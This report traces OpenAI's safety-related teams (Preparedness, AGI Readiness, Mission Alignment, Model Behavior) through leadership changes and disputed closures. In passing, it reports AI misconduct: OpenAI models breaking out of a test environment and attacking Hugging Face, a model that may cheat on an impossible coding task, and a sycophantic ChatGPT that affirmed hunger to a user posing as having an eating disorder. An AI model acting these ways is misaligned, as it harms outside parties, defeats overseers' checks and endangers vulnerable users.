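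OpenAI had not announced that Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness. The public learned of it from his LinkedIn page, where he wrote in mid-April 2025 that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. His profile now listed him as the former head of Preparedness. Obsolete noticed the post, asked OpenAI about it and published an article the next day.

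Candela gave personal reasons. He had been a manager since 2009, had not written code for years and increasingly felt that he was talking about things he had never built. At the July event, he said Altman had offered him a bigger job, but he had asked to be an intern instead. He spent three months testing how well models answered health questions, then became head of recruiting. His account does not hint at a disagreement over safety. He would have been unlikely to mention one at a company event, but he also stayed at OpenAI in a senior job, unlike Leike, who left in protest.

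It's not clear exactly when Candela stopped leading the team. He said he was "wrapping up my stint on preparedness" at the end of 2024, but according to his LinkedIn post, the internship started in late March 2025. He may have handed over his duties gradually between those dates.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in the new version of the framework, which the company published that same day, and would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. The spokesperson also said that the company had restructured its safety work. All governance was now under the Safety Advisory Group, and several teams shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

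So OpenAI was already describing preparedness as the work of several teams in April 2025, fifteen months before it supposedly disbanded the Preparedness team. The arrangement that drew so much attention in 2026 may have been the end of a gradual change.

### More than ten months without a permanent head

OpenAI did not publicly name a successor to Candela in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that Preparedness had no dedicated permanent head after he left. Two people with other jobs probably came closest to filling the role. The OpenAI spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group, had been "functionally heading up all of the governance work" since about February, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Johannes Heidecke ran Safety Systems, which included the vacant post.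 Patwardhan may have continued to manage the team from day to day, but the reports that describe her in this role date from 2024.

This division made it hard even for insiders to tell who was responsible. A former employee wrote to Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" and that it was never really clear what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

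On December 27, 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned that it would be "a stressful job" and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately." Rogelberg named Madry as the previous head and did not mention Candela, who was the last to hold the job.

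The duties in the job listing, as described by SiliconANGLE, were close to those of the original team. The new head would lead the technical strategy for the framework, work out how people might misuse models, test the models' abilities, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. Altman wrote in his post that he wanted someone to help defenders use AI in cybersecurity without helping attackers, to decide how to release biological capabilities, and to gain confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. These three problems were the tracked categories of 2025. Altman also mentioned the effects of models on users' mental health, which was outside those categories. OpenAI faced several lawsuits at the time over suicides and delusions linked to ChatGPT.

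Altman announced on February 3, 2026, that Dylan Scandinaro had the job. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang, 2026) reported that Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said the two would work together on changes across the whole company. Scandinaro wrote that advanced AI could bring great benefits but also "extreme and even irrecoverable harm," and that there was not much time to prepare.

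Testing continued during the vacancy. In December, OpenAI warned that some upcoming models could reach the high grade for cybersecurity risk, and by early February it had disclosed that a new coding model had done so. Staff could evidently grade a model without a head of Preparedness, so any harm from the vacancy is more likely to have been in work that needs someone senior, such as arguing with executives over an unwelcome result.

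### Did OpenAI disband the team in July 2026?

Scandinaro held the post for less than six months. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations in July and that Heidecke left. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI disputed this on August 18 in statements to TNW and Engadget, though the two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest.

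| | Financial Times report, as TNW and other outlets relayed it | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| The team | OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| The work | Senior staff in existing teams each took a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity | Separate research leaders cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement |
| Reporting line | No manager named | All three leaders report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety |
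| Scandinaro | Stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI that improves itself | No longer head of Preparedness, as Engadget understood it |

Both sides accept that the work continues, that different people are responsible for different subjects, and that Scandinaro no longer runs the team. They disagree about whether the people doing the work still form a team. TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

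Two of the outlets that had repeated the Financial Times report reacted differently to the denial. Engadget changed its headline and apologized for inaccurate information. It wrote in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that it "understands" Scandinaro's move to be the only change to the team, but gave no source. TNW left its article as it was and added a note at the top. It conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but pointed out that the company had not disputed the new division of work and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget's apology is weak evidence for OpenAI's version because the outlet mentioned no new information except the company's statement and its own understanding of the leadership change.

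OpenAI's stated reasons also do not establish whether it moved the team or disbanded it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the aim as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. That aim is consistent with either, and OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2024 when it disbanded Superalignment.

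The existence of three research leaders does not prove that the Preparedness team survived, because disbanding ends a team as a unit with its own leader and mandate. TNW reported that OpenAI decided in early August to slow its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. Someone at OpenAI was therefore still measuring dangerous capabilities after July, but it could have been a Preparedness team or a cybersecurity group that no longer belonged to one.

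The team seems to have lost its own leader. OpenAI did not mention a successor to Scandinaro in its statement, and Jain is in charge of safety as a whole. The self-improvement leader in the statement may be Scandinaro, who would then have gone from running the team to being one of three equals. Still, the lack of a leader doesn't prove that the team has ended. Preparedness had no permanent head for most of 2025, and OpenAI later advertised the job and filled it. In 2026, however, the company divided the team's subjects among several leaders, which looks more like replacing the post than leaving it vacant.

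The team's mandate is harder to judge. The three subjects in OpenAI's statement match the tracked categories of the 2025 framework, so each of those risks has someone responsible for it. But the original mandate also included work that belongs to no single subject, such as looking for unknown risks, running safety drills and combining all the results in a regular report. OpenAI has not said who does this work now.

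This work matters because the risks overlap, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first framework. A model that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company, as OpenAI's models did to the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, needs both hacking skill and the ability to act for a long time without instructions. A specialist in only one of these might underestimate the danger of a model that has both. Jain can combine the findings, but also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

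There are also good reasons to divide the work by subject. TNW noted that warnings sent to a central risk team may just be filed away, and that the people who write its assessments often aren't the ones closest to the models. A biologist who works alongside the engineers training a model may find a problem earlier and have a better chance of getting it fixed. If that was OpenAI's aim, it could have a sound case for the change, though it would still have disbanded the team.

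On the evidence so far, OpenAI probably kept the staff and most of the tasks but abolished the post that coordinated them. Whether the team was disbanded, as the Financial Times says and OpenAI denies, depends on whether the three leaders' staff still work as one group under Jain, with a shared plan and a joint report, or now belong to separate teams with other priorities.

OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a list of the team's members and the name of the person who compiles its report to the Safety Advisory Group. Former members could also say whether they still shared a manager below Jain after July. TNW proposed a different test, whether OpenAI announces its next safety pause itself or someone else discovers it. That would be a good test of the company's openness, but OpenAI could pass it with or without a Preparedness team.

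## AGI Readiness, the team that advised on preparation for AGI

The end of AGI Readiness is undisputed, unlike that of Preparedness. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced on Wednesday, October 23, 2024, that he would leave OpenAI that Friday. OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams. It is less clear whether OpenAI closed the team because Brundage was leaving or Brundage left because the job had shrunk.

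### Two kinds of readiness

In his post *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors. A company could be ready while the world is not if, for example, it guards its most capable model well but a less careful competitor sells a similar one to anyone who pays.

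Preparedness, by contrast, tested particular models. If OpenAI were training a model that might be able to break into banks' computer systems, Preparedness would ask whether the model could do it and whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop criminals from using it that way. AGI Readiness would ask what OpenAI and governments should do if several companies were going to have such models within a year. Staff could answer the first question by testing the model, but not the second, because it also depends on banks, laws and competitors.

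Brundage disliked the term AGI, despite the team's name, because it suggests a single threshold that AI either has or hasn't crossed. He used "ready for AGI" to mean roughly ready to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems." Shortly before he left, his team was working out a scale of AI levels, and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI.

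### Advice without authority

Brundage joined OpenAI as a research scientist on its policy team and became head of policy research before moving to AGI Readiness. He credited the two teams he led, Policy Research and AGI Readiness, with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outside experts look for problems in a model. He also credited them with driving the first several system cards (reports on a model's risks and how the company tested for them) and publishing work on regulation and the control of computing power. He did not say which team did what.

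Rosie Campbell, who worked with Brundage, described the team's task more narrowly in her testimony at the Musk trial. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, she said the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability. In a farewell message to colleagues in 2024, she said she had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility that AI systems could be sentient. She was glad OpenAI had supported such neglected and "slightly weird" research.

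Brundage described his job as advising OpenAI's executives and board. Access to the board was valuable because it let an employee tell the directors about problems that executives might prefer to play down. Brundage thanked his managers over the years without naming them, so his post does not show which executive the team reported to.

However, Brundage did not mention any power to approve or delay anything, and his team, unlike Preparedness, had no fixed place in the product schedule. He wrote that a company's culture matters especially in frontier AI because regulation leaves many decisions to the people who work there. An adviser without the authority to make decisions depends on that culture even more than other employees do.

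### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave several related reasons and said it was hard to rank them. One was that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own rules, but "the constraints have become too much." He gave no example of a paper that the company had blocked or changed. In an earlier dispute, Altman reportedly tried to remove Helen Toner from the board because he found an academic paper she had co-written too critical of OpenAI's approach to safety.

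He also wanted to be independent. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He observed that when someone at an AI company warns that AI is advancing quickly and governments need to hurry, people often dismiss the warning as hype.

Finally, Brundage thought he could do more for the world's readiness for AGI from outside OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were. This argument applied mainly to policy research. He thought that safety and security work more often belonged inside a company, and he still encouraged most people to take jobs at OpenAI.

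Brundage thanked Altman and another executive, Jason Kwon, among many others, for comments on earlier drafts of the post, so its friendly tone is weak evidence that he had no stronger complaints. His complaint about publishing limits is more credible because he kept it in a post that Altman had commented on. His parting message to colleagues was a little sharper, and referred to a feeling within OpenAI that "speaking up has big costs," according to Business Insider.

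### "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready"

In the post's most quoted sentence, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab (a company developing the most capable AI) was ready for AGI, and that the rest of the world was not ready either.

He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He also distinguished being ready in October 2024 from being on track to be ready when it mattered. He thought the latter would depend on how safety culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how difficult safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

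With these qualifications, the sentence is less of an accusation than it sounds, because a company that doesn't yet have AGI can be unready for it without having done anything wrong. But readiness may have begun to matter sooner than many people expected. In September 2026, OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI has not published the gaps that Brundage described to its executives and board, so outsiders cannot tell how many it had closed by then.

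### OpenAI's response

An OpenAI spokesperson told Quartz that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry, where he could have "an impact on a wider scale." heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* reported that OpenAI gave no reason for dissolving the team, and Digital Watch's *Miles Brundage exits OpenAI to focus on independent research* reported that the company had not said who would take over his responsibilities.

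It also offered to support his next project with money, credits to use its models, and early access to new ones. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had assured him it would not review his publications in return. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. The offer would have given him more freedom to publish than he had as an employee, perhaps because readers do not take an outsider's paper as the company's position. He later founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which he runs, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

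### Did the team close because its leader left?

Brundage's resignation explains when OpenAI closed the team better than it explains why. OpenAI eventually replaced the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness after they moved on, and it could have appointed another adviser on AGI. AGI Readiness may have been harder to continue than most teams, because it shared its name with Brundage's job title and probably owed much of its standing to his access to the leadership, but OpenAI still chose not to replace him.

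Some signs suggest that Brundage's job was shrinking before he left. The company's Economic Research team, led by Pamela Mishkin, had "until recently" been part of AGI Readiness and was about to move under a new chief economist. A month earlier, OpenAI had created Mission Alignment, which was to take over some of his projects. But he may have told the company about his plans well before he told the public, in which case OpenAI was preparing for his departure rather than prompting it.

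Brundage himself did not write that the role had narrowed. He said he had already given the company much of his advice, which could mean that he had finished the job or that he saw no point in repeating himself. He did not say whether OpenAI had followed the advice. Most likely, he chose to leave, largely because of the limits on his policy research, and OpenAI then chose not to keep the post.

The reorganization led at least one team member, Campbell, to leave OpenAI. She testified that members could look for other jobs at the company, but that she did not see any in which she could do the work she wanted. In her farewell message, she cited both Brundage's exit and the end of the team as reasons for leaving.

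### Economic research after the move

Economic Research continued to work on the same subject under a new manager, Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor who had coordinated semiconductor policy at the White House. He became OpenAI's first chief economist in October 2024, assigned to lead research into how AI would affect growth, jobs and longer-term trends in the labor market.

In September 2025, Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, left after growing frustrated with limits on publishing. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to a WIRED report relayed in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo, summarizing the same report, wrote that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Four sources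 told WIRED that at least two members of the team had quit over the issue, according to Landymore's *Closed Book*. Cunningham moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it also has to work on solutions because it puts AI into the world. A spokesperson defended the team's research as rigorous.

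These news stories all depend on WIRED's largely anonymous sources, though Cunningham's complaint comes from a written message. Kwon's answer does not rule out the problem Cunningham described. An economist can publish a finding that AI is eliminating jobs as soon as the analysis is sound. But if the company wants to present a solution at the same time, it may delay publication for months without anyone deciding to suppress the finding.

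OpenAI's limits on publishing predate the move to Chatterji, since Brundage had complained about them before it took effect. Brundage objected to how much the review process restricted his choice of subjects, but did not accuse OpenAI of hiding unwelcome results. Cunningham's charge of selective publication is more serious because if OpenAI released only its findings about higher productivity, readers would get a false picture of AI's effect on work even if every figure was correct.

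### Who advised on AGI after 2024

Brundage's broader advisory role had no obvious successor for about twenty months. Mission Alignment handled some of his projects until OpenAI disbanded that team in early 2026, and Kolter testified that other teams did some of the research. In June 2026, Dean Ball said he would lead a new OpenAI team, Strategic Futures, to work on frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies and had often criticized both the industry and the government.

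The new team works on subjects close to Brundage's two kinds of readiness. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, quotes Ball as writing in his newsletter that the team covers public policy, such as proposals for legislation, and governance within the company. Xu (2026), in *OpenAI权力洗牌*, an article on the Chinese site ifeng, adds the limits on self-improving AI and the effects of AGI on the labor market.

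Ball's team reports to Kwon, the chief strategy officer, a different or at least clearer reporting line than AGI Readiness had. The published descriptions do not mention advice to the board. The new team may have more influence on the company's plans than a separate adviser had, but if Kwon disagrees with its advice, the directors may never hear it. Helping to write the company's legislative proposals also makes it harder to do the impartial policy research that Brundage wanted to do. The new team has no reported power to delay a model.

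Other departments now work on some of the same subjects. In June 2026, OpenAI's Global Affairs department published *OpenAI public policy agenda*, which has sections on workers whose jobs change and on society's resilience to AI. Product Policy, which writes rules for how people may use OpenAI's technology, has advertised for a scientist to study AI's effects on well-being, learning and trust. The scientist's work may contribute to outside publications "where appropriate," according to the advertisement, *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*.

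OpenAI employees can publish opinions about AGI, at least on the company's own site. In August 2026, OpenAI started an essay series called *Intelligence Age*. In *The future of the firm*, two employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, asked whether AI would widen differences in pay, among other questions. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) considered how people could keep control of their institutions. Both essays carry notes that the views are the authors' own. The essays are not evidence against Cunningham's complaint, which concerned research findings rather than opinions.

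The Economic Research Exchange, which OpenAI (2026) launched in June, is more relevant to that complaint. It lets selected outside economists use OpenAI's tools and data to study AI's effects. The projects go through "review processes," but OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it could block a paper it disliked. If these economists publish findings that embarrass the company, such as large job losses among ChatGPT's users, that would be good evidence that it has become less guarded.

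## Mission Alignment, the team for the company's stated purpose

A month before AGI Readiness closed, OpenAI created Mission Alignment, another team concerned with what AGI would do to the world. It put Joshua Achiam, a research scientist who had joined as an intern in 2017, in charge. The team focused on OpenAI's stated mission, but when it closed in early 2026, several news outlets described it, because of its name, as a team that kept AI models safe.

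### Two meanings of alignment

The "alignment" in Mission Alignment referred to whether OpenAI's conduct fits its promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity, not to aligning AI models. A company can succeed at one and fail at the other. If OpenAI built an AGI that did exactly what its users intended, then sold it to a single government, the model would be aligned but the company would have abandoned its mission. Another company might give all its profits to the poor and still release a model that deceives people.

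The two problems also require different work. A researcher can study a model's alignment by giving the model a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly and seeing whether it admits this or cheats. Experiments like this cannot show whether a company's prices, contracts and ownership serve the public, so someone has to examine the company's decisions about them and argue with the executives who make those decisions.

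### The day of the departures

Sam Altman announced Achiam's new job on September 25, 2024, in a note to staff that he also posted on X. Most of the attention went to the rest of the note, about the departures of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research. Altman wrote that the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably" (Axios, *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*, 2024). He conceded that the change was abrupt but explained that "we are not a normal company" (Hetzner, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, 2024).

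Achiam's task was to ensure that the company's culture and operations fit its goals, according to the technology site Maginative's summary of the note. He would report directly to Altman, as would Mark Chen, the new head of research. On paper, Mission Alignment had better access to the chief executive than most OpenAI safety teams had.

The mission was a sensitive subject that week. OpenAI was planning to end its nonprofit's control of the company while raising money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. Hetzner relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman might receive a 7% stake. A spokesperson had said that the nonprofit would continue to exist because it was "core" to the mission, but didn't explain what it would do. Only three of the company's eleven founders remained, and one of them, Greg Brockman, was on leave.

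Altman may have created the post partly to reassure employees who worried about all this. He did not say so, and a company about to change its structure also needed someone to think about its purpose. But Achiam could not settle disputes as Murati had. Fortune reported that she had often had to resolve arguments between researchers who put safety first and the commercial staff. As chief technology officer, she had the rank to do it. Achiam could try to persuade both sides, but there is no sign that Altman gave him the authority to decide between them.

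### What the team did

OpenAI's profile of Achiam described the job as helping the organization with "defining and evangelizing the mission." In a February 2026 talk that OpenAI (2026) published, Achiam said he had worked on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it to help more people, and what new kinds of risk might fall outside existing safety frameworks.

Part of the team's work was outreach. In an October 2025 discussion published by OpenAI (2025), the host, Natalie Cone, credited Achiam's team with collaborating with philanthropists, holding a meeting for university faculty, and leading much of OpenAI's work with members of the OpenAI Forum, the company's network of outside experts. Achiam mentioned a series of events in several cities to help nonprofits use AI.

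Achiam had done technical safety research before this and was still interested in safety. He said he had gradually come to see some questions about what is safe as matters for "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk." In the process he described, people first say which outcomes they find acceptable, others turn the answers into specifications, and engineers then build systems that meet them. Technical alignment research mostly concerns the last step, but Achiam's interest had moved to the first. That is still safety work in a broad sense, so reporters who called Mission Alignment a safety team were partly right.

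However, Achiam himself spoke of the safety teams as separate from his own. In the October discussion he said, "I also hear from the safety teams," and reported that they wished they could run more experiments. He did not mention any experiments by his own team.

Platformer counted seven employees on the Mission Alignment team when it closed, and Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, counted six or seven. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, and grew a great deal afterward. Even at the start, the team would have been about one employee in 250. A team of that size could advise executives and write explanations for staff, but it could not have reviewed more than a few of the company's decisions closely.

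The job also combined two roles that are hard to reconcile, telling executives when they are departing from the company's mission and convincing the public that they aren't. Achiam was doing the latter in the October discussion, held days after OpenAI completed its restructuring, when he praised the new structure and said, "Critics think we're not sincere, but we are in fact totally sincere." Altman evidently listened to him, since Altman (2025) thanked him for reviewing drafts of the essay *Three Observations*. Achiam may have been just as frank with Altman in private about the company's faults, but people outside the company could see only his promotion of the mission.

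### Whether it could stop anything

Two Chinese articles from July 2026 suggest that Achiam once had real power over products. Lü (2026), writing for the business news site Yicai, reported that Achiam lost the right to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist. Xu wrote that Achiam no longer had a veto and that Silicon Valley analysts generally saw the new post as an empty title. Neither article quotes a document or names anyone who saw Achiam use such a power.

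The other evidence, however, suggests that the team probably had no decision right over releases to lose. When Achiam explained in October 2025 who decides "what gets released and what the safety standards have to be," he named the board's Safety and Security Committee. He did not mention a role for his own team, though this would have been an obvious time to do so. OpenAI later called the team "a support function," which is an odd description of a group that could block a launch. Altman may well have asked Achiam's opinion before some releases, but that would not have given the team a right to decide.

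### The end of the team and the confusion about it

Platformer reported on February 11, 2026, that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment in the preceding weeks, and described the team's purpose accurately.

Other reports then confused Mission Alignment with OpenAI's Alignment team, which did technical research and still existed. The mistake began when a job advertisement for the Alignment team was quoted as a description of Mission Alignment's work. The news site TechCrunch later described the closed team as one designed "to communicate the company's mission to the public and to its own employees," in a passage that the website Ftrain reproduced. But the article's web address still describes a team "which focused on safe and trustworthy AI development."

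The first description spread anyway. On February 12, Panda (2026) wrote in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that OpenAI had formed the team so that its models "remained safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values." Panda therefore counted it as the second "core safety-focused unit" that the company had closed, after Superalignment. Data Phoenix tried to combine the two versions by describing the team as a communications group that also had some responsibility for safe AI, because it checked that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with the mission.

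OpenAI said the closure was part of the routine reorganizations of a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the team's members had moved to different roles with similar work, but did not name the roles. If their work is similar, the company may still do most of what the team did. Explaining the mission to new employees, for example, does not require a separate team.

Checking whether the company follows its mission is harder to divide among teams. An employee in sales or communications who thinks a contract conflicts with the mission has to complain to a manager who may have negotiated it. When the Mission Alignment team existed, the same employee could at least have gone to someone who reported to Altman and whose job included considering such concerns.

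It's not clear how much of this checking the team still did by 2026. Altman's assignment to Achiam had covered the company's culture and operations, but OpenAI's February 2026 description mentioned only helping employees and the public understand the mission and the impact of AI. Either the mandate had narrowed over the team's roughly sixteen months, or the company left out the more demanding half when it explained why the closure was routine.

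### The chief futurist

Achiam announced his next job in a newsletter from OpenAI's Global Affairs department, which handles the company's relations with governments. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he wrote that his goal was to support the mission "by studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond." He had one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies.

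In his February talk, Achiam called the role "novel and experimental." He said it covered AI's effects on society, the economy, science and security. He hoped to publish a detailed explanation of an important idea roughly every two weeks, and promised to be open with the public about what could go wrong as well as what could go right. He also favored new or larger social safety nets, in case AI changed the economy faster than people could adapt.

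One of Achiam's main interests was what happens when countries can get better advice from AI by running more chips. An AI model often gives a better answer to a hard question if it has more computing power. Achiam compared this to chess, where a program that looks ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that looks only five. Similarly, a country with more chips could let its AI think longer about a dispute with a rival and would probably find the better strategy. Its rivals would then want to match it. If one country pulled far ahead, the others might feel threatened even if it meant them no harm. Achiam thought this called for research like that of the 1950s and 1960s on nuclear strategy, especially on how to calm a crisis once it has begun.

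The comparison with chess has limits, because chess players can see the whole board and countries can't. More thinking does not help much if a country is wrong about its rival's intentions. Achiam's more general point, that countries would compete for computing power for strategic reasons, doesn't depend on the comparison being exact.

The first paper from the new office was also about international security. Achiam and Pruet wrote it with others at OpenAI, including Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarized it in the same newsletter. By her account, the paper argues that experts disagree so widely about how fast AI will advance that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, since a government that waits for better evidence may lose time to its competitors.

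The table compares Achiam's two jobs.

| | Head of Mission Alignment | Chief futurist |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | OpenAI's culture and operations; helping staff and the public understand the mission | How AI will change the world |
| Reporting line | Altman, as of September 2024 | Not announced |
| Decision right | None confirmed | None; Achiam said he gave his "two cents" |
| Resources | Six or seven people | Achiam and Pruet |
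| Freedom to publish | No published rules | Planned articles about every two weeks; no published rules on review |

The mandate changed the most. Achiam continued to study the effects of AI on the world, as he had when he led Mission Alignment, but his job description no longer included responsibility for the company itself. He still joined internal discussions about OpenAI's technology, in which he said he would "advocate for something that's in the public interest," though any senior employee could do that.

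He also lost most of his staff, which matters less for a writer than for the head of a department. He may have become freer to publish, at least on subjects such as geopolitics, where an unwelcome conclusion would rarely embarrass OpenAI. A finding that the company's own products were doing harm would have been a better test of that freedom.

### Achiam's testimony in May 2026

Three months into the new job, Achiam testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described an all-staff meeting in February 2018, attended by about 50 to 60 employees, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk, a cofounder, was about to leave the board. Achiam asked him whether developing AGI at Tesla, Musk's car company, would come at the expense of safety, and Musk called him a "jackass."

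Qin (2026), in an article on the Chinese site ScienceNet, reported that several of Achiam's colleagues thanked him afterward for the question, including Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic. They gave him a golden statuette of a donkey, inscribed with encouragement to keep being a jackass for safety.

Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, counted Achiam among several witnesses who rebutted Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. Six days earlier, according to The Mendocino Voice, three witnesses had suggested to the same jury that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission: a former employee who had worked on safety, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and an expert on nonprofits.

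The 2018 meeting is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats its safety staff, though it is good evidence about Musk's temper. Achiam kept his job after challenging Musk in front of the whole company, and he eventually reported to the chief executive. But Musk was leaving and had no say in Achiam's later career. Criticizing Altman in 2024 or 2026 would have been a different kind of risk. Achiam also had an obvious reason to avoid harming the company's case, since he was still an OpenAI employee when he testified. Some of the company's critics may be biased in the other direction because they left on poor terms.

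### Departure after nearly nine years

Achiam announced his resignation in early July 2026, less than six months after becoming chief futurist, with July 24 as his last day. He wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving. According to Qin, he had long been thinking about it and felt the moment was right. He thought he could serve the mission outside a frontier lab now that the whole world had some idea of what AI could do. His post was hopeful about the future and ended with a tribute to safe AGI. OpenAI had not named a successor.

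Lü presented the resignation as another typical case in an exodus of safety staff, and cited unnamed people in the industry who thought OpenAI's plans to go public were eroding its original values. Xu connected the resignation to the arrival of Dean Ball, who started as head of Strategic Futures on July 6. In Xu's view, a policy specialist with Washington connections was replacing an idealist.

Ball's new team covers some of the same subjects, but Ball announced his move in June, before Achiam's resignation became public, and OpenAI did not describe Ball as a replacement. Achiam may have told the company about his plans earlier, so the two events could still be related.

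Achiam's farewell was friendly, but he may have been privately disappointed. He had gone from leading a team under Altman to working with one colleague, and he left within months. Many people would resign after a change like that without any dispute over safety. Unlike Jan Leike, who had complained publicly about OpenAI's priorities, Achiam gave no sign of disagreement, so his resignation alone is poor evidence that the company was neglecting safety.

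### Was it a successor to Superalignment?

Gizmodo's guess that Mission Alignment "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment has some basis. OpenAI created Mission Alignment four months after it dissolved Superalignment, the names are similar, and Achiam had a background in safety research. Lü noted that Achiam had specialized in safe exploration, the study of how an AI system can learn by trial and error without doing damage.

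The mandates, however, had almost nothing in common. Unlike Superalignment, Mission Alignment had no deadline and no technical problem to solve. Even if it had succeeded in getting OpenAI's staff to understand the company's purpose and act on it, they would still not have known how to check the work of a superintelligent system.

Mission Alignment also differed from Superalignment in its staff. It was less than a third of the size, and none of the reports on it mention a member who came from the older team. It had no known claim on the computing power that OpenAI had promised for alignment research, though work such as meeting with philanthropists needed very little.

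Superalignment published experiments on whether a weaker model can control a stronger one. Achiam said Mission Alignment's work involved reading, writing and talking with experts, and the paper from his next office was about relations between countries. This work may be valuable, but it can't replace experiments on models.

Mission Alignment had much more in common with AGI Readiness, and took over some of its projects. Both teams advised the company's leaders, studied the effects of AGI on society and had no known power to delay a product. OpenAI's technical alignment researchers were on other teams the whole time, so closing Mission Alignment did not take them off their research.

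## Model Behavior, the team that shaped how ChatGPT responds

Model Behavior, a team of about 14 researchers, worked on how ChatGPT talks to people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Joanne Jang, who founded the team, led it until August 2025, when OpenAI moved it into post-training.

### Why a chatbot's manner matters for safety

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users *sycophancy*. If someone asks about a bad plan to spend their savings on opening a restaurant, a chatbot that praises the plan may cost them the money, even if every fact in its answer is correct. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model's answers appeal to the quirks of the people who rate them without getting better.

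False reassurance is more dangerous for someone who is ill. In April 2025, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, reports that one of its replies was "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Safeguards against malicious people would probably not help here, because the user isn't trying to hurt anyone else.

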